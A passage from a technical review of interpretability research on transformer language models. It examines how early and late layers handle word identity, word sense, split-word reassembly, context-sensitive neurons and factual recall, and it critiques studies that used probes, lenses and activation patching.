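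By contrast, *Does Representation Matter* reports that intermediate layers consistently give better representations for downstream tasks than final layers. The disagreement is partly over the word "intermediate", which can mean any layer before the last. Rizwan and colleagues' best scores usually came from the last few layers, but not always from the final layer.

Earlier work had linked the best representations to compression in the middle layers, where the vectors within a text vary along fewer directions. Rizwan and colleagues instead found the best representations in later layers, after the vectors had spread out again. One of their embedding models, with bidirectional attention, had a valley even though its compression hardly changed with depth, so compression alone can't be the cause of the valley.

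The shape may also depend on the model and the measure. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) measured what share of each layer's top predictions were real words. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the share started high and fell by layers 6 to 8, where the predictions were rare character sequences and strings of punctuation. The curves for GPT-2 and Pythia looked very different. This measures what a layer would output, so it doesn't directly test whether the input word is still present in the layer.

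### How much of the overlap is form

Sentence vectors mix many words together. Ait Hou and Hwa looked at single words, using 407 nouns and verbs with more than one sense and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the activations of MLP neurons for pairs of sentences in which the target words shared their form, their sense, both or neither. From the average similarity $M$ in each condition they computed

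$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same form, different sense}} - M_{\text{different form, same sense}}}{M_{\text{both the same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}.$$

Suppose that sharing a form raises the similarity by $F$, sharing a sense raises it by $S$, and the two effects add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa found they nearly did. Then $R_{\text{lex}} = (F-S)/(F+S)$, and the share of the total increase that comes from form is $(1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$. In GPT-2 Small, $R_{\text{lex}}$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the share due to form fell from about 87% to 65%.

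Depth therefore shifts the balance towards meaning, but form still contributed more than meaning at every layer of every model they tested. The shift was not always steady. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, $R_{\text{lex}}$ dropped from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.26 in the eleventh, rose to 0.48 in the twenty-first, and ended at 0.26. In ELECTRA, another model that reads in both directions, $R_{\text{lex}}$ was higher in the last layer than in any layer from the second to the eleventh.

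These figures probably understate the role of meaning, because two synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, while two occurrences of one form are identical by definition. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so it can't use clues that come after a word, which may be one reason the ratio fell further in BERT.

The influence of form is also concentrated in surprisingly few directions. When Ait Hou and Hwa removed 20 directions from the neuron activations, at most 1% of the total, the gap between shared form and shared sense shrank by 37% to 51%. When they removed 50, the gap reversed. A few directions that carry word form can thus dominate a similarity score even when the others hold a good deal of information about sense. Their results compare how word identity is kept and how meaning is selected within the same layer.

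### Where word meaning peaks

If a model moved from form to meaning, its last layers should be the best place to read a word's sense. Liu and colleagues looked for the best layer in the 32-layer version of Llama 2 by testing whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At a given layer, they compared the word's vectors from the two sentences and answered "same" if their similarity passed a threshold set on separate examples.

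In "the bank of the river", a left-to-right model forms the vector at "bank" before it has read "river". Liu and colleagues therefore also wrote each sentence twice and took the word's vector from the second copy, after the model had read the whole sentence once. In a third version, they asked the model to give the word's meaning in one word and used the vector at the end of that prompt.

| Vector used | Best layer | Accuracy there |
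|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, word in the plain sentence | 11 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, word in the repeated sentence | 8 | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, end of the prompt | 21 | 72.7% |
| BERT-large, word in the plain sentence | 22 | 71.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, and people reach about 80%. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a peak around layers 6 to 8. Layer 6 was best only for the plain sentence with no correction for the tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions. With the correction, the best layers for the word itself were 8 and 11, a quarter to a third of the way through the network.

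After the peak, the word's own vector became a poorer guide to its meaning, though still better than chance. The vector at the token just before the repeated word became a better guide with depth. The model predicts the next word at that position, so the deeper layers do represent the word's meaning, but one position earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers are used to understand the current word and the higher layers to predict the next one. In BERT, by contrast, the best layer was near the top.

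*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) argues that models have a lexical store with semantic information about every word in their vocabulary. On this account, some meaning is present before the first layer, and the layers adapt it to the context. The embedding doesn't determine which sense of "bank" applies, because every occurrence starts from the same token vector.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, report that word senses separate most in the middle layers, where Rizwan and colleagues' sense probes did badly. They measured the distance between vectors for the same word in two contexts. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers and fell back to 0.42 in the late layers, but the model's predictions for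 the two contexts kept diverging. If that is right, a small distance between vectors in a late layer can still make a large difference to the output.

The sentences Scott and colleagues used weaken the claim that the distances reflect word senses. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with a sentence about going to the bank to deposit money. In both, the clue to the meaning comes after "bank", so the model can't have used it when computing the vector for "bank". The vectors differ because the words before "bank" differ. Control pairs, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and its reverse, had much smaller distances, but the two sentences in each pair contain the same words. The study is better evidence that the middle layers separate contexts than that they separate word senses.

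### Dictionary words and their endings

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained two sets of probes across 25 models and six languages. One set identified the dictionary word, treating "walk" and "walked" as the same, and the other identified the inflection, grouping "walked" with "jumped".

Linear probes for a word's dictionary form were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers of the English models and got worse with depth. Accuracy fell less in the larger left-to-right models than in BERT and its relatives. The steepest decline was in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Inflection was easy to read at every depth, with probe accuracy of 90% or more in most languages. It may persist better than the dictionary form because grammatical endings constrain which words can follow.

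Li and Subramani also trained control probes on arbitrary labels, one for each word form. The inflection probes beat these controls by 40 to 60 percentage points, but the probes for dictionary words hardly beat them. A probe could therefore learn that "walk" and "walked" belong together about as well as it could learn any other label for them. This undermines the idea that early layers represent dictionary words as such. The result is still decent evidence that word forms are easy to tell apart in those layers, because a probe can't memorise labels for forms it can't distinguish.

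Unlike Rizwan and colleagues, Li and Subramani found no general recovery of word identity in the later layers. However, they tested for the dictionary word, while Rizwan and colleagues tested for the exact token. Li and Subramani also acknowledge that the decline in word identity may occur because dictionary words are harder to identify than inflections, since there are far more of them.

### Abstract or specific to the word

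The word "walk" can be a noun or a verb. A model could represent the verb by combining what it knows about "walk" with what it knows about verbs, or it could have a representation specific to "walk" as a verb. Linguists have long argued over the same question about people. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far each description fits three Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens and three OPT models of similar width trained on a small corpus of the kind of language available to children.

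They averaged the vectors for each word $i$ in each class $c$ and split the average $M$ into parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is what a word contributes in both classes, $\beta$ is what all members of a class share, and $\gamma$ is the remainder. Suppose, in a single dimension, that "walk" averages 5 as a noun and 9 as a verb, while "run" averages 3 as either. The overall average is 5. "Walk" adds 2 and being a verb adds 1, so the predicted value for "walk" as a verb is 8. The actual value is 9, so $\gamma$ is 1.

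For 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, the word component made up 66% to 85% of this structure in the last layer, and the component specific to the combination made up 10% to 25%. The combination component was nearly absent at the embedding and grew with depth. It was smaller, at 5% to 9%, in a second test with 49 nouns used as subjects and as objects. Even with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ removed, probes in the largest Pythia model could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

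Context is the obvious alternative explanation, because nouns and verbs appear in different surroundings. To control for it, Houghton and colleagues first divided each word's occurrences into two halves and counted only the structure that both halves shared, which removes effects specific to particular sentences. They then trained a map to predict the vector at a word from the vector just before it, using only words outside the test set. The map captures what context contributes regardless of which word follows. It explained 8% to 21% of the combination-specific component in the last layer, and a nonlinear map explained hardly any more.

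This rules out context that enters the vector in the same way for every word. The component still depends on context, as it must, because "walk" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb. The remaining effect comes from the word and its context together. Some of it may arise from the nonlinearity of neural networks. Small networks trained on an artificial language with no such combined effects still formed a slight one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from the test's error rate.

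The study also estimates how much word identity remains in the last layer. There, word identity alone accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between vectors, and the particular context accounted for most of the rest. This supports the view that form matters at every depth more strongly than the triplets do, because it concerns individual words and doesn't depend on a choice of paraphrases. It is evidence about whether the model keeps a word's identity, while the variation specific to the combination of word and context has more to do with selecting how the word is being used.

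### Why this doesn't mean that words form late

Nearly all these results are compatible with the word-building view, since a vector can keep the identity of "arian" long after the model has joined it to "Libert". The experiments that test when this joining happens place it in early layers, and Busigin and Pinter's probes at the end of split words indicate the same layers as their activation patching.

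Sentence similarity bears even less on the question. If a tokenizer gave every word its own token, the model would have no tokens to join, but it could still fail the triplet in the same way, because the distractor about the motorcycle would share nearly all its words with the anchor. Houghton and colleagues' test words also needed almost no joining, since Pythia's tokenizer split none of them and the other tokenizer split only eight. Li and Subramani did include split words, but read each one from its last token because earlier research had found the whole word's meaning there.

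The results do count against the stronger claim, often made alongside word-building, that the middle layers work on concepts independent of the words used to express them.

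## The view that early layers already use wider context

Information about the wider text already appears in a model's first layers, and information about word form persists into its last. Joining the pieces of a word takes only a few tokens of context, but some attention in the first layer of GPT-2 Small reaches back over hundreds of tokens. Attention with that range would be of little use if the early layers only joined word pieces.

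### A summary of the surrounding text

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson sorted the heads in that layer by how their attention changes with distance. Some attend mostly to nearby tokens, some attend about equally to the whole text, and some attend broadly with a slow decline. Gibson studied six heads of the slowly declining kind. For a given current token, the attention such a head pays to position $i$ is approximately

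$$a_i = \frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,c(x_j)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight that position $i$ would get if every token were the same, and $c(x_i)$ adjusts that weight for the actual token. The approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

The divisor is awkward because it depends on all the earlier tokens at once. But for a broad head, it is an average over many tokens, so it changes little from text to text. If tokens were independent random draws, the divisor's variance would be proportional to $\sum_i p_i^2$. That sum is 1 for a head that attends to a single token and 0.005 for one that spreads its attention evenly over 200. Since tokens in real text aren't independent, Gibson also measured the divisors on 1,000 texts. They were fairly stable, except in texts, such as computer code, with an unusual share of very common words.

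Gibson therefore ran a single ordinary passage, the calibration text, through the model and reused its divisors for every other text. The rest of the calculation needs only the weights. Because first-layer heads read the embeddings directly, one can work out in advance how much each token in the vocabulary pushes a given neuron up or down. If $u_j(t)$ is that amount for neuron $j$ and token $t$, the six heads together add roughly

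$$\sum_i p_i\,u_j(x_i)$$

to the neuron's input, where $p_i$ is now a typical weight for the six. This is a weighted word count. Suppose the heads spread their attention evenly over 100 tokens, and "favour" contributes 8 to some neuron, "Labour" 6 and "color" −7. A passage with "favour" twice and "Labour" once then adds 0.22 to the neuron's input, while a passage with "color" three times subtracts 0.21.

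To find the neurons most sensitive to this sum, Gibson kept those with at least 20 tokens whose contributions exceeded a threshold. At least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons qualified, and Gibson mentions hundreds in all. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English: "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" push it up, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" push it down. This neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons that respond to properties absent from that text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion, program code or the rules of role-playing games. The top 50 tokens for a neuron about elections include "tarian", from "Libertarian". This fragment counts as evidence of the topic even if no attention head has joined it to "Liber".

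On 1,000 random texts, the estimates for a typical neuron had a correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contributions. The estimates were consistently too low for the Bible, where very common words are unusually frequent. The published list probably makes the neurons look tidier than they are, because Gibson had another language model label them and told it to leave out any with odd or offensive tokens. The accuracy check covers only the six heads' contribution, not the neuron's final activity, and Gibson didn't test whether later layers use these neurons. Models such as Pythia encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which makes them much harder to analyse this way.

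Counting words gives the vector at "the" information about words hundreds of tokens away, which is unrelated to keeping that token's identity or joining it to its neighbours. It could still be called lexical processing, because the sum depends only on which tokens occur and roughly how far back, and can't represent who did what to whom. It could also help select a word's meaning, since a neuron that responds to financial text would be a useful clue to the sense of "bank".

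Evidence from larger models is thinner. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that activity in the lowest layers of ordinary left-to-right models depends heavily on the task. When a Llama model had to work out who received an object, 2,821 early neurons responded strongly to adjectives and other modifiers. On an arithmetic puzzle, more than 1,000 responded to numerical or technical content, but the puzzle's prompt is full of numbers, so these neurons may be responding only to the current token. The study's masked diffusion models, which fill in gaps anywhere in a text, are a better example of wide context. Their active early neurons tended to respond to broad cues about genre, and the number of active neurons was similar for both tasks.

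### Common words as first guesses

Early layers may also contribute to predicting the next token before they have much context. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and read each layer's top candidate for the next token. In Pythia-6.9B, the first layer's top candidate was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. By the last layer, a different token had replaced about 80% of those early candidates. The other three models tested showed a similar pattern.

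These readings come from the tuned lens, which adds a trained step to the logit lens. The tuned lens converts a layer's vector $h$ into $Ah + b$ and then applies the model's unembedding. Each layer has its own $A$ and $b$, trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

This kind of training could produce the pattern by itself. If a vector contained no information about the next token, the lens would do best by giving each token a probability equal to its average frequency, so its top candidate would always be the most common token. The 75% figure may therefore mean only that the first layer's vector contains little that the lens can use to narrow down the next token. The plain logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers, but Gupta and colleagues attribute this to that lens's inability to decode those layers.

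The tuned lens was checked in two ways. In the first check, the average probability it gave each token in the early layers matched that token's average in the final predictions. This is weak evidence, because training pushes the lens towards the right averages whatever the vector contains. In the second, the lens was retrained with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top candidate in the early layers, so its weight in the training can't explain the pattern. Neither check shows that the model uses these candidates as guesses.

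The same doubt applies to the finding that words such as "the" and "of" first reached the top of the list around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. If the lens tends to rank "the" first whenever it has little information, "the" will seem to be predicted early each time it turns out to be correct.

The top candidates could show no effect of context even with Gibson's neurons present. For example, information that a text is British might raise the probability of "colour" tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, while "the" remains the top candidate at 5%.

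Gupta and colleagues also found that, on multiple-choice questions, the valid answer letters rise to the top of the list within the first half of the model, before later layers choose between them. To test this without the lens, they copied the vector at the answer position from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the vector came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. The early vector at that position hadn't yet determined the kind of answer, so this is better evidence about the layers leading up to the middle than about the first few.

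### "Diana, Princess of Wales"

*Patchscopes* (2024) presents a way to make a model describe one of its own vectors in words. The researchers ran a name several tokens long through Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 40 layers, and saved the vector at the name's last token. They then gave the model a list of names with descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", ending in an "x" with no description. They replaced the vector at "x" with the saved one, at the same layer, and let the model continue the text.

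For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions changed with the layer that supplied the vector:

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title held by queens and other royal women |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

At deeper layers, the description covered more of the name, from right to left. The description of "Will Smith" similarly changed from the Smithsonian museum to a rock band called Smith and then to the actor. For 200 popular and 200 rare names, the descriptions became more like those on Wikipedia over the first five layers, then slowly less so. Scores were much lower for the rare names. The later decline is probably due to a flaw in the method. After describing Paris Hilton correctly, the model began explaining that "x" is a placeholder,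 because the early layers of the second run had still processed the "x".

The Diana example is good evidence that the saved vector identifies her by layer 6. Word-building can explain that, if we count a whole name as a word. The example looks like factual recall because nothing in the name says that Diana was Charles's first wife, but the saved vector need not contain that fact. In the second run it passes through all the remaining layers, which can retrieve facts about Diana as long as the vector identifies her. *Patchscopes* likewise notes, about its own experiments on facts, that a model may be able to work out an attribute from a vector that doesn't explicitly encode it.

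### From a name to facts about it

Measuring when the facts themselves appear in a name's vector requires reading the vector before later layers can add them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by applying the unembedding directly to the vector at the name's last token. For each name, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it, then counted how many of the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens were among them. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

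This share rose with depth to nearly 50%. The average of a name's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. The layers therefore add associations that aren't obvious from the embeddings. Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment.

To find which components add them, Geva and colleagues zeroed either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the name's last token in ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLPs reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. If enrichment only joined tokens, removing attention should have had a much larger effect, because only attention can bring information about "Iron" to "Man". The result suggests that early MLPs retrieve associations stored in their weights.

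The contrast may be less sharp than it looks from these numbers. Attention in the layers after the ten blocked ones could still read the rest of the name. Some of the 88% could also come from general damage to the model, as in any ablation. And a word that appears in a Wikipedia paragraph about Iron Man isn't necessarily a fact about him. But Geva and colleagues did show that the enrichment is useful. When they gave later attention heads an early version of the name's vectors, the heads extracted the correct answer up to 50% less often.

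Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, separate the two jobs explicitly. They summarise earlier research as showing that early attention first gathers a name into its last token, and that MLPs then load facts about it. They looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer a question about it:

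1. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the name's vectors after a given layer. They looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German".
2. They then skipped as many of the layers before that point as they could. In the skipped layers, they used vectors from the same question about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English".

Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and the name's vectors were usually ready by the early-middle layers. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found at least one longer, deeper alternative set of layers for most facts. So these models normally retrieve the facts in the early layers but can also use later ones.

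The roles of attention and MLPs also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important for factual recall in GPT-style models, but finds that early attention matters more in Qwen models. So Geva and colleagues' result may not apply to every model.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) traces where a name's identity affects the answer. In early and middle layers, copying the vector at the name from one prompt into another transferred the identity 90–100% of the time, while copying the vector at the end of the prompt did so only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, the success rates were reversed. The early successes are weak evidence about processing, because replacing a name's vector near the input is almost the same as changing the name in the prompt. The reversal is more informative because it shows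 that the information moves to the final position only in late layers. Until then, the model can keep building its representation of the name and adding facts to it at the name's own position.

Combining tokens into words and recalling facts therefore seem to overlap. A model has to identify Diana before it can retrieve facts specific to her, but it can retrieve facts about Wales or princesses while it is still putting the name together.

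### Drug classes

A study of medical knowledge also found causally important MLPs in the early layers. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-8B. They asked, for example, whether ergotamine or araldite belongs to the "vasoconstrictor agents". Changing the class to "bronchoconstrictor agents" reverses the correct answer. They copied activations from the original question into the changed one and calculated

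$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{changed}}},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers. A result of 0 means that the copying had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

Copying the output of a single MLP had little effect, so Khwaja and colleagues copied windows of ten layers. The early MLPs, in layers 0 to 10, had strong effects at the drug class name, with an average maximum of 0.76. The maximum at the prompt's last token was 0.80. The effect was much larger at the middle tokens of the class name than at its last token, whereas earlier work on factual recall had found that the last token of a name was the important one.

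The wording of the questions may explain this difference. Both "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" end in "agents", so the tokens that distinguish them come earlier. Later attention can read those tokens directly, so the information doesn't have to reach "agents" first.

Khwaja and colleagues also conclude that the meaning of a drug class is spread over several tokens. They trained probes to distinguish opposed classes, such as "adrenergic alpha-agonists" and "adrenergic alpha-antagonists". Probes on individual tokens performed close to chance, while probes on the sum of all the tokens' vectors were almost perfect.

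But the summed probes were already perfect at the embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The sum there depends only on which tokens are present, so the probe could tell the classes apart by their spelling. The poor results for individual tokens were also to be expected, because "Adrenergic alpha" comes before the two names differ, and in a left-to-right model those tokens can't contain information about the ending.

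The patching results are more convincing than the probes because they show that early MLP outputs at the class name influence the answer. They don't show whether those MLPs retrieve medical knowledge or join the pieces of an uncommon word such as "vasoconstrictor", since either could produce the effect.

### Room for several jobs

Supporters of the word-building view can accept most of these findings. Neurons for topics, guesses at common words and facts about names would add to detokenization in the early layers rather than replace it. Busigin and Pinter found that only a small subset of heads in the second layer carries information from one piece of a word to the next, so the other heads could serve other functions. In GPT-2 Small, the head that Kamoda and colleagues found matching "iens" with " sap" is in the same layer as Gibson's broad heads.

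The reply can also grant that early layers use context but hold that they use less of it than later ones. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) compares models' layers with recordings of readers' brain activity. It summarises earlier research as showing that the lowest layers are the least specific to context. Its own results link early to middle layers with the identity of the current word and deeper layers with the state of the passage. This supports calling the early layers *mainly* lexical, but, at least in GPT-2 Small, Gibson's neurons would be hard to explain if those layers only processed words.

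### Telling a mixed role from a mainly lexical one

Researchers still disagree about how much of the early layers' work depends on wider context. A list of striking neurons can't settle this, because it doesn't show what the other neurons do. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) instead examines every neuron in Qwen3.8-27B, which has 17,408 in each of its 64 layers. It finds that neurons respond to a mix of language, topic and abstract pattern, in proportions that depend on depth. In Gemma 4 models, by contrast, this arrangement forms only in the first layers, and the rest of the network shows little structure by topic or pattern. The balance in early layers may therefore differ between model families.

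Researchers could also measure the balance between word identity and wider context in the residual stream, using the decomposition that Houghton and colleagues applied to nouns and verbs. They would replace the two grammatical classes with two kinds of text, such as British and American, and test words that are common in both. If early layers are mainly lexical, the component for the kind of text should be tiny there and grow only in later layers.

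Attention patterns alone would be a poor guide to whether a head uses wider context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far a head's attention departs from what the types of tokens in the text predict. Heads that always attend to their own position hardly depart at all. One head in the tenth layer (layer 9, counting from zero) departs strongly, apparently because information about the document's topic affects where it attends. Gibson's heads would probably count as predictable by this measure because their attention depends only weakly on content, even though what they copy reveals the topic.

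A direct test would compare two kinds of activation patching in the same early layers. The first would use a single-token word, such as "bank", after two passages that end with the same few words but differ earlier, one about rivers and one about money. The researcher would copy an early layer's output at "bank" from one run into the other. The second would use split words that differ only in their first piece, like "poor" and "error". Later heads could hide the effect of the first patch by reading the distant text again, so the researcher would have to block their access to that text in both runs. If changing the distant text then affected the model's later vectors and predictions much less than changing a piece of the word did, the early layers would be mainly lexical. Effects of similar size would suggest a mixed role.

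## How a split word is put back together

Busigin and Pinter have run the split-word half of that comparison. To find which components join the pieces and at which layer, they copied activations between runs that differed in one piece of one word. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that early layers cause whole-word representations to form.

### A yardstick for a joined word

Testing whether a model has joined "po" and "or" requires something to compare the result with. This is why Busigin and Pinter split only words that the tokenizer would keep whole, 8,933 of them for Llama 2-7B. The model processes each word twice, once as the single token "poor" and once as "po" + "or". Canonicity is the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors late in the network:

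$$C = \cos\big(h^{30}_{\text{split}},\; h^{30}_{\text{whole}}\big).$$

Here $h^{30}$ is the residual stream after the second-to-last layer (Layer 30, counting from zero), at the word's final or only token. The last layer is a poor place to measure because it reshapes the stream to predict the next token.

In Llama 2-7B, canonicity had a rank correlation of −0.86 with the divergence between the model's predictions for the split and the intact word, so similar vectors went with similar predictions. The split "show" + "n" scored only 0.29, and the model continued it with "ights", much as it continued "advance" + "d" with "raft". "Sh" + "own" scored 0.96 and hardly changed the predictions, even though this split makes no grammatical sense.

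Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that canonicity compares the model only with itself. A model might represent a split word in another way that later layers can use just as well, and canonicity would count this as a partial failure.

### Pairs that differ in one piece

Busigin and Pinter paired high-canonicity splits with low-canonicity splits that shared one token. In 6,409 pairs the two words end in the same token, as in "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). In another 6,254 pairs the words begin with the same token, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). The model read each split on its own, after a start-of-text marker.

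In each test they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run. They then let the failed run finish and measured how far its late vector had moved towards the vector for the intact successful word, such as "poor". As in the study of drug classes, the score is the share of the gap that the patch closes. A score of 100% means the failed run came as close to the intact word's vector as the successful run did.

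When both words end in "or", only attention can introduce a difference at that position. Copying the attention output of the second layer (the paper's Layer 1) raised average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful split itself scored 0.91, so this closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component at any layer. Patching the first layer's attention had no effect, although it could in principle also have read the earlier piece.

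When both words begin with "fo", the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. It had almost nothing to transfer, because the attention outputs in the two runs had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. Copying the second layer's MLP output instead closed 53% of the gap.

Busigin and Pinter conclude that the model joins the pieces in two stages. Attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. The evidence for the MLP's part is less secure than the matching percentages make it look. In the "folder" run, the MLP output may only reflect the token "lder", which on its own could point strongly to "folder". Copying that output into the "food" run would then close much of the gap even if the MLP had combined nothing.

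The pairs that end in the same token avoid this problem, because their MLP outputs can differ only through information that attention has brought in. For these pairs, the largest MLP effect was 28%, in the third layer (Layer 2), and the effect declined gradually in later layers. So the MLPs do use the information about the first piece, but this processing is spread across several layers.

Two controls make the attention result more convincing. With the patch, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Copying the attention output of an unrelated word raised the figure only to 3.9%. Busigin and Pinter also patched ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no joining. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for these sequences. Second-layer attention therefore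 does more for split words than its routine copying from the previous token.

Each pair had to differ in canonicity by at least 0.30, which selects splits that the model handles unusually differently rather than a random sample of words. The percentages therefore show where the mechanism is, but they don't measure how much a typical word depends on it.

### Three heads and a weak signal

Most of the attention effect comes from three heads in the second layer. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of those two effects (24%).

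Nearly all of this effect came through the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, the keys or the attention patterns changed almost nothing. In the terms of the 2021 framework, the effect depends on what the heads copy (the OV circuit), and where they attend (the QK circuit) hardly differs between the two runs. This is partly because the experiment's input contains only the opening marker and the two pieces, so a head can attend to only three positions. In ordinary text, it has to find the right piece among hundreds of tokens.

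The three heads don't write the finished word. Their output had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the signal is weak but consistent. The strength of the heads' output in that direction had a rank correlation of 0.52 with canonicity. The heads also can't be writing a general signal that the joining has worked, because their output is nearly the same for "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", and only one of the two succeeds.

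*Information Flow Routes* (2024) had already found heads of this kind in the lower layers of Llama 2-7B. It traced how much each component contributed to the residual stream on 1,000 ordinary sentences, without patching. Some heads carried information from a word's earlier pieces to its later ones, and these heads were among the most important in their layers. The paper did not count heads that simply attend to the previous token. This evidence is correlational, but it comes from running text in which the tokenizer itself had split the words.

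### Does the MLP look the word up?

The ablation described earlier, which lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, removed the second layer's MLP output at the last piece. Removing the first layer's MLP output lowered canonicity by a similar amount, although that layer had not stood out in the patching experiments. Beyond the fourth layer (Layer 3), removing any single MLP output left canonicity above 0.93. The MLPs that can't easily be replaced are therefore at the very bottom of the network. Even so, 0.78 is well above the 0.65 average of the worst fifth of splits, so no one MLP is solely responsible for putting the word back together.

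Busigin and Pinter then multiplied the second layer's MLP output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They reject the lookup account of Kaplan and colleagues because canonicity changed smoothly, with no sudden step.

The smooth curve doesn't settle the question, because a lookup could produce it too. Suppose the stream contains $(1, 0)$, an MLP retrieves the stored vector $(0, 1)$, and the intact word's vector is $(1, 1)$. Scaling the retrieved vector by $\alpha$ gives a similarity of

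$$\frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}},$$

which is 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$, 1 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.86 at $\alpha = 4$. The curve rises and falls smoothly even though the retrieval was all-or-nothing. A better test would scale the *input* that the MLP receives from attention and look for a threshold in what it writes.

The two positions may also be closer than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. The experiments do contradict a stricter view, in which one MLP looks up one entry and writes the finished word.

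### Relays in longer words

Many words have more than two pieces, so Busigin and Pinter extended their pairs to words of up to six pieces. One pair is "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", which differ only in the first piece. To find how many layers it takes to join the pieces, they copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. By the earliest layer where this closes 80% of the gap, the residual stream at the last piece contains most of the necessary information.

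In Llama 2-7B that was the third layer (Layer 2) for words split into two pieces, the sixth (Layer 5) for three pieces, and the seventh (Layer 6) for six, which is about a fifth of the way through the network. The third piece adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one.

Distance from the last piece also matters. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the model reached the threshold two layers sooner than when they differed in the first.

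The middle positions could be passing information along, as in the framework's paths through two heads. To test this, Busigin and Pinter reversed the patch by taking a successful run and replacing the streams at the middle positions with those from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both words, so any damage at the last piece must come from information about the first piece stored at those positions.

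In five-piece words, each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this range shifted about one layer deeper with each successive position, so information spreads along the word from left to right. Replacing all the middle positions at once reduced canonicity by at most 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The drop in five-piece words was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the middle positions can partly substitute for one another in passing information along. Most of the canonicity remained, which suggests that the last piece also gets information directly from the first.

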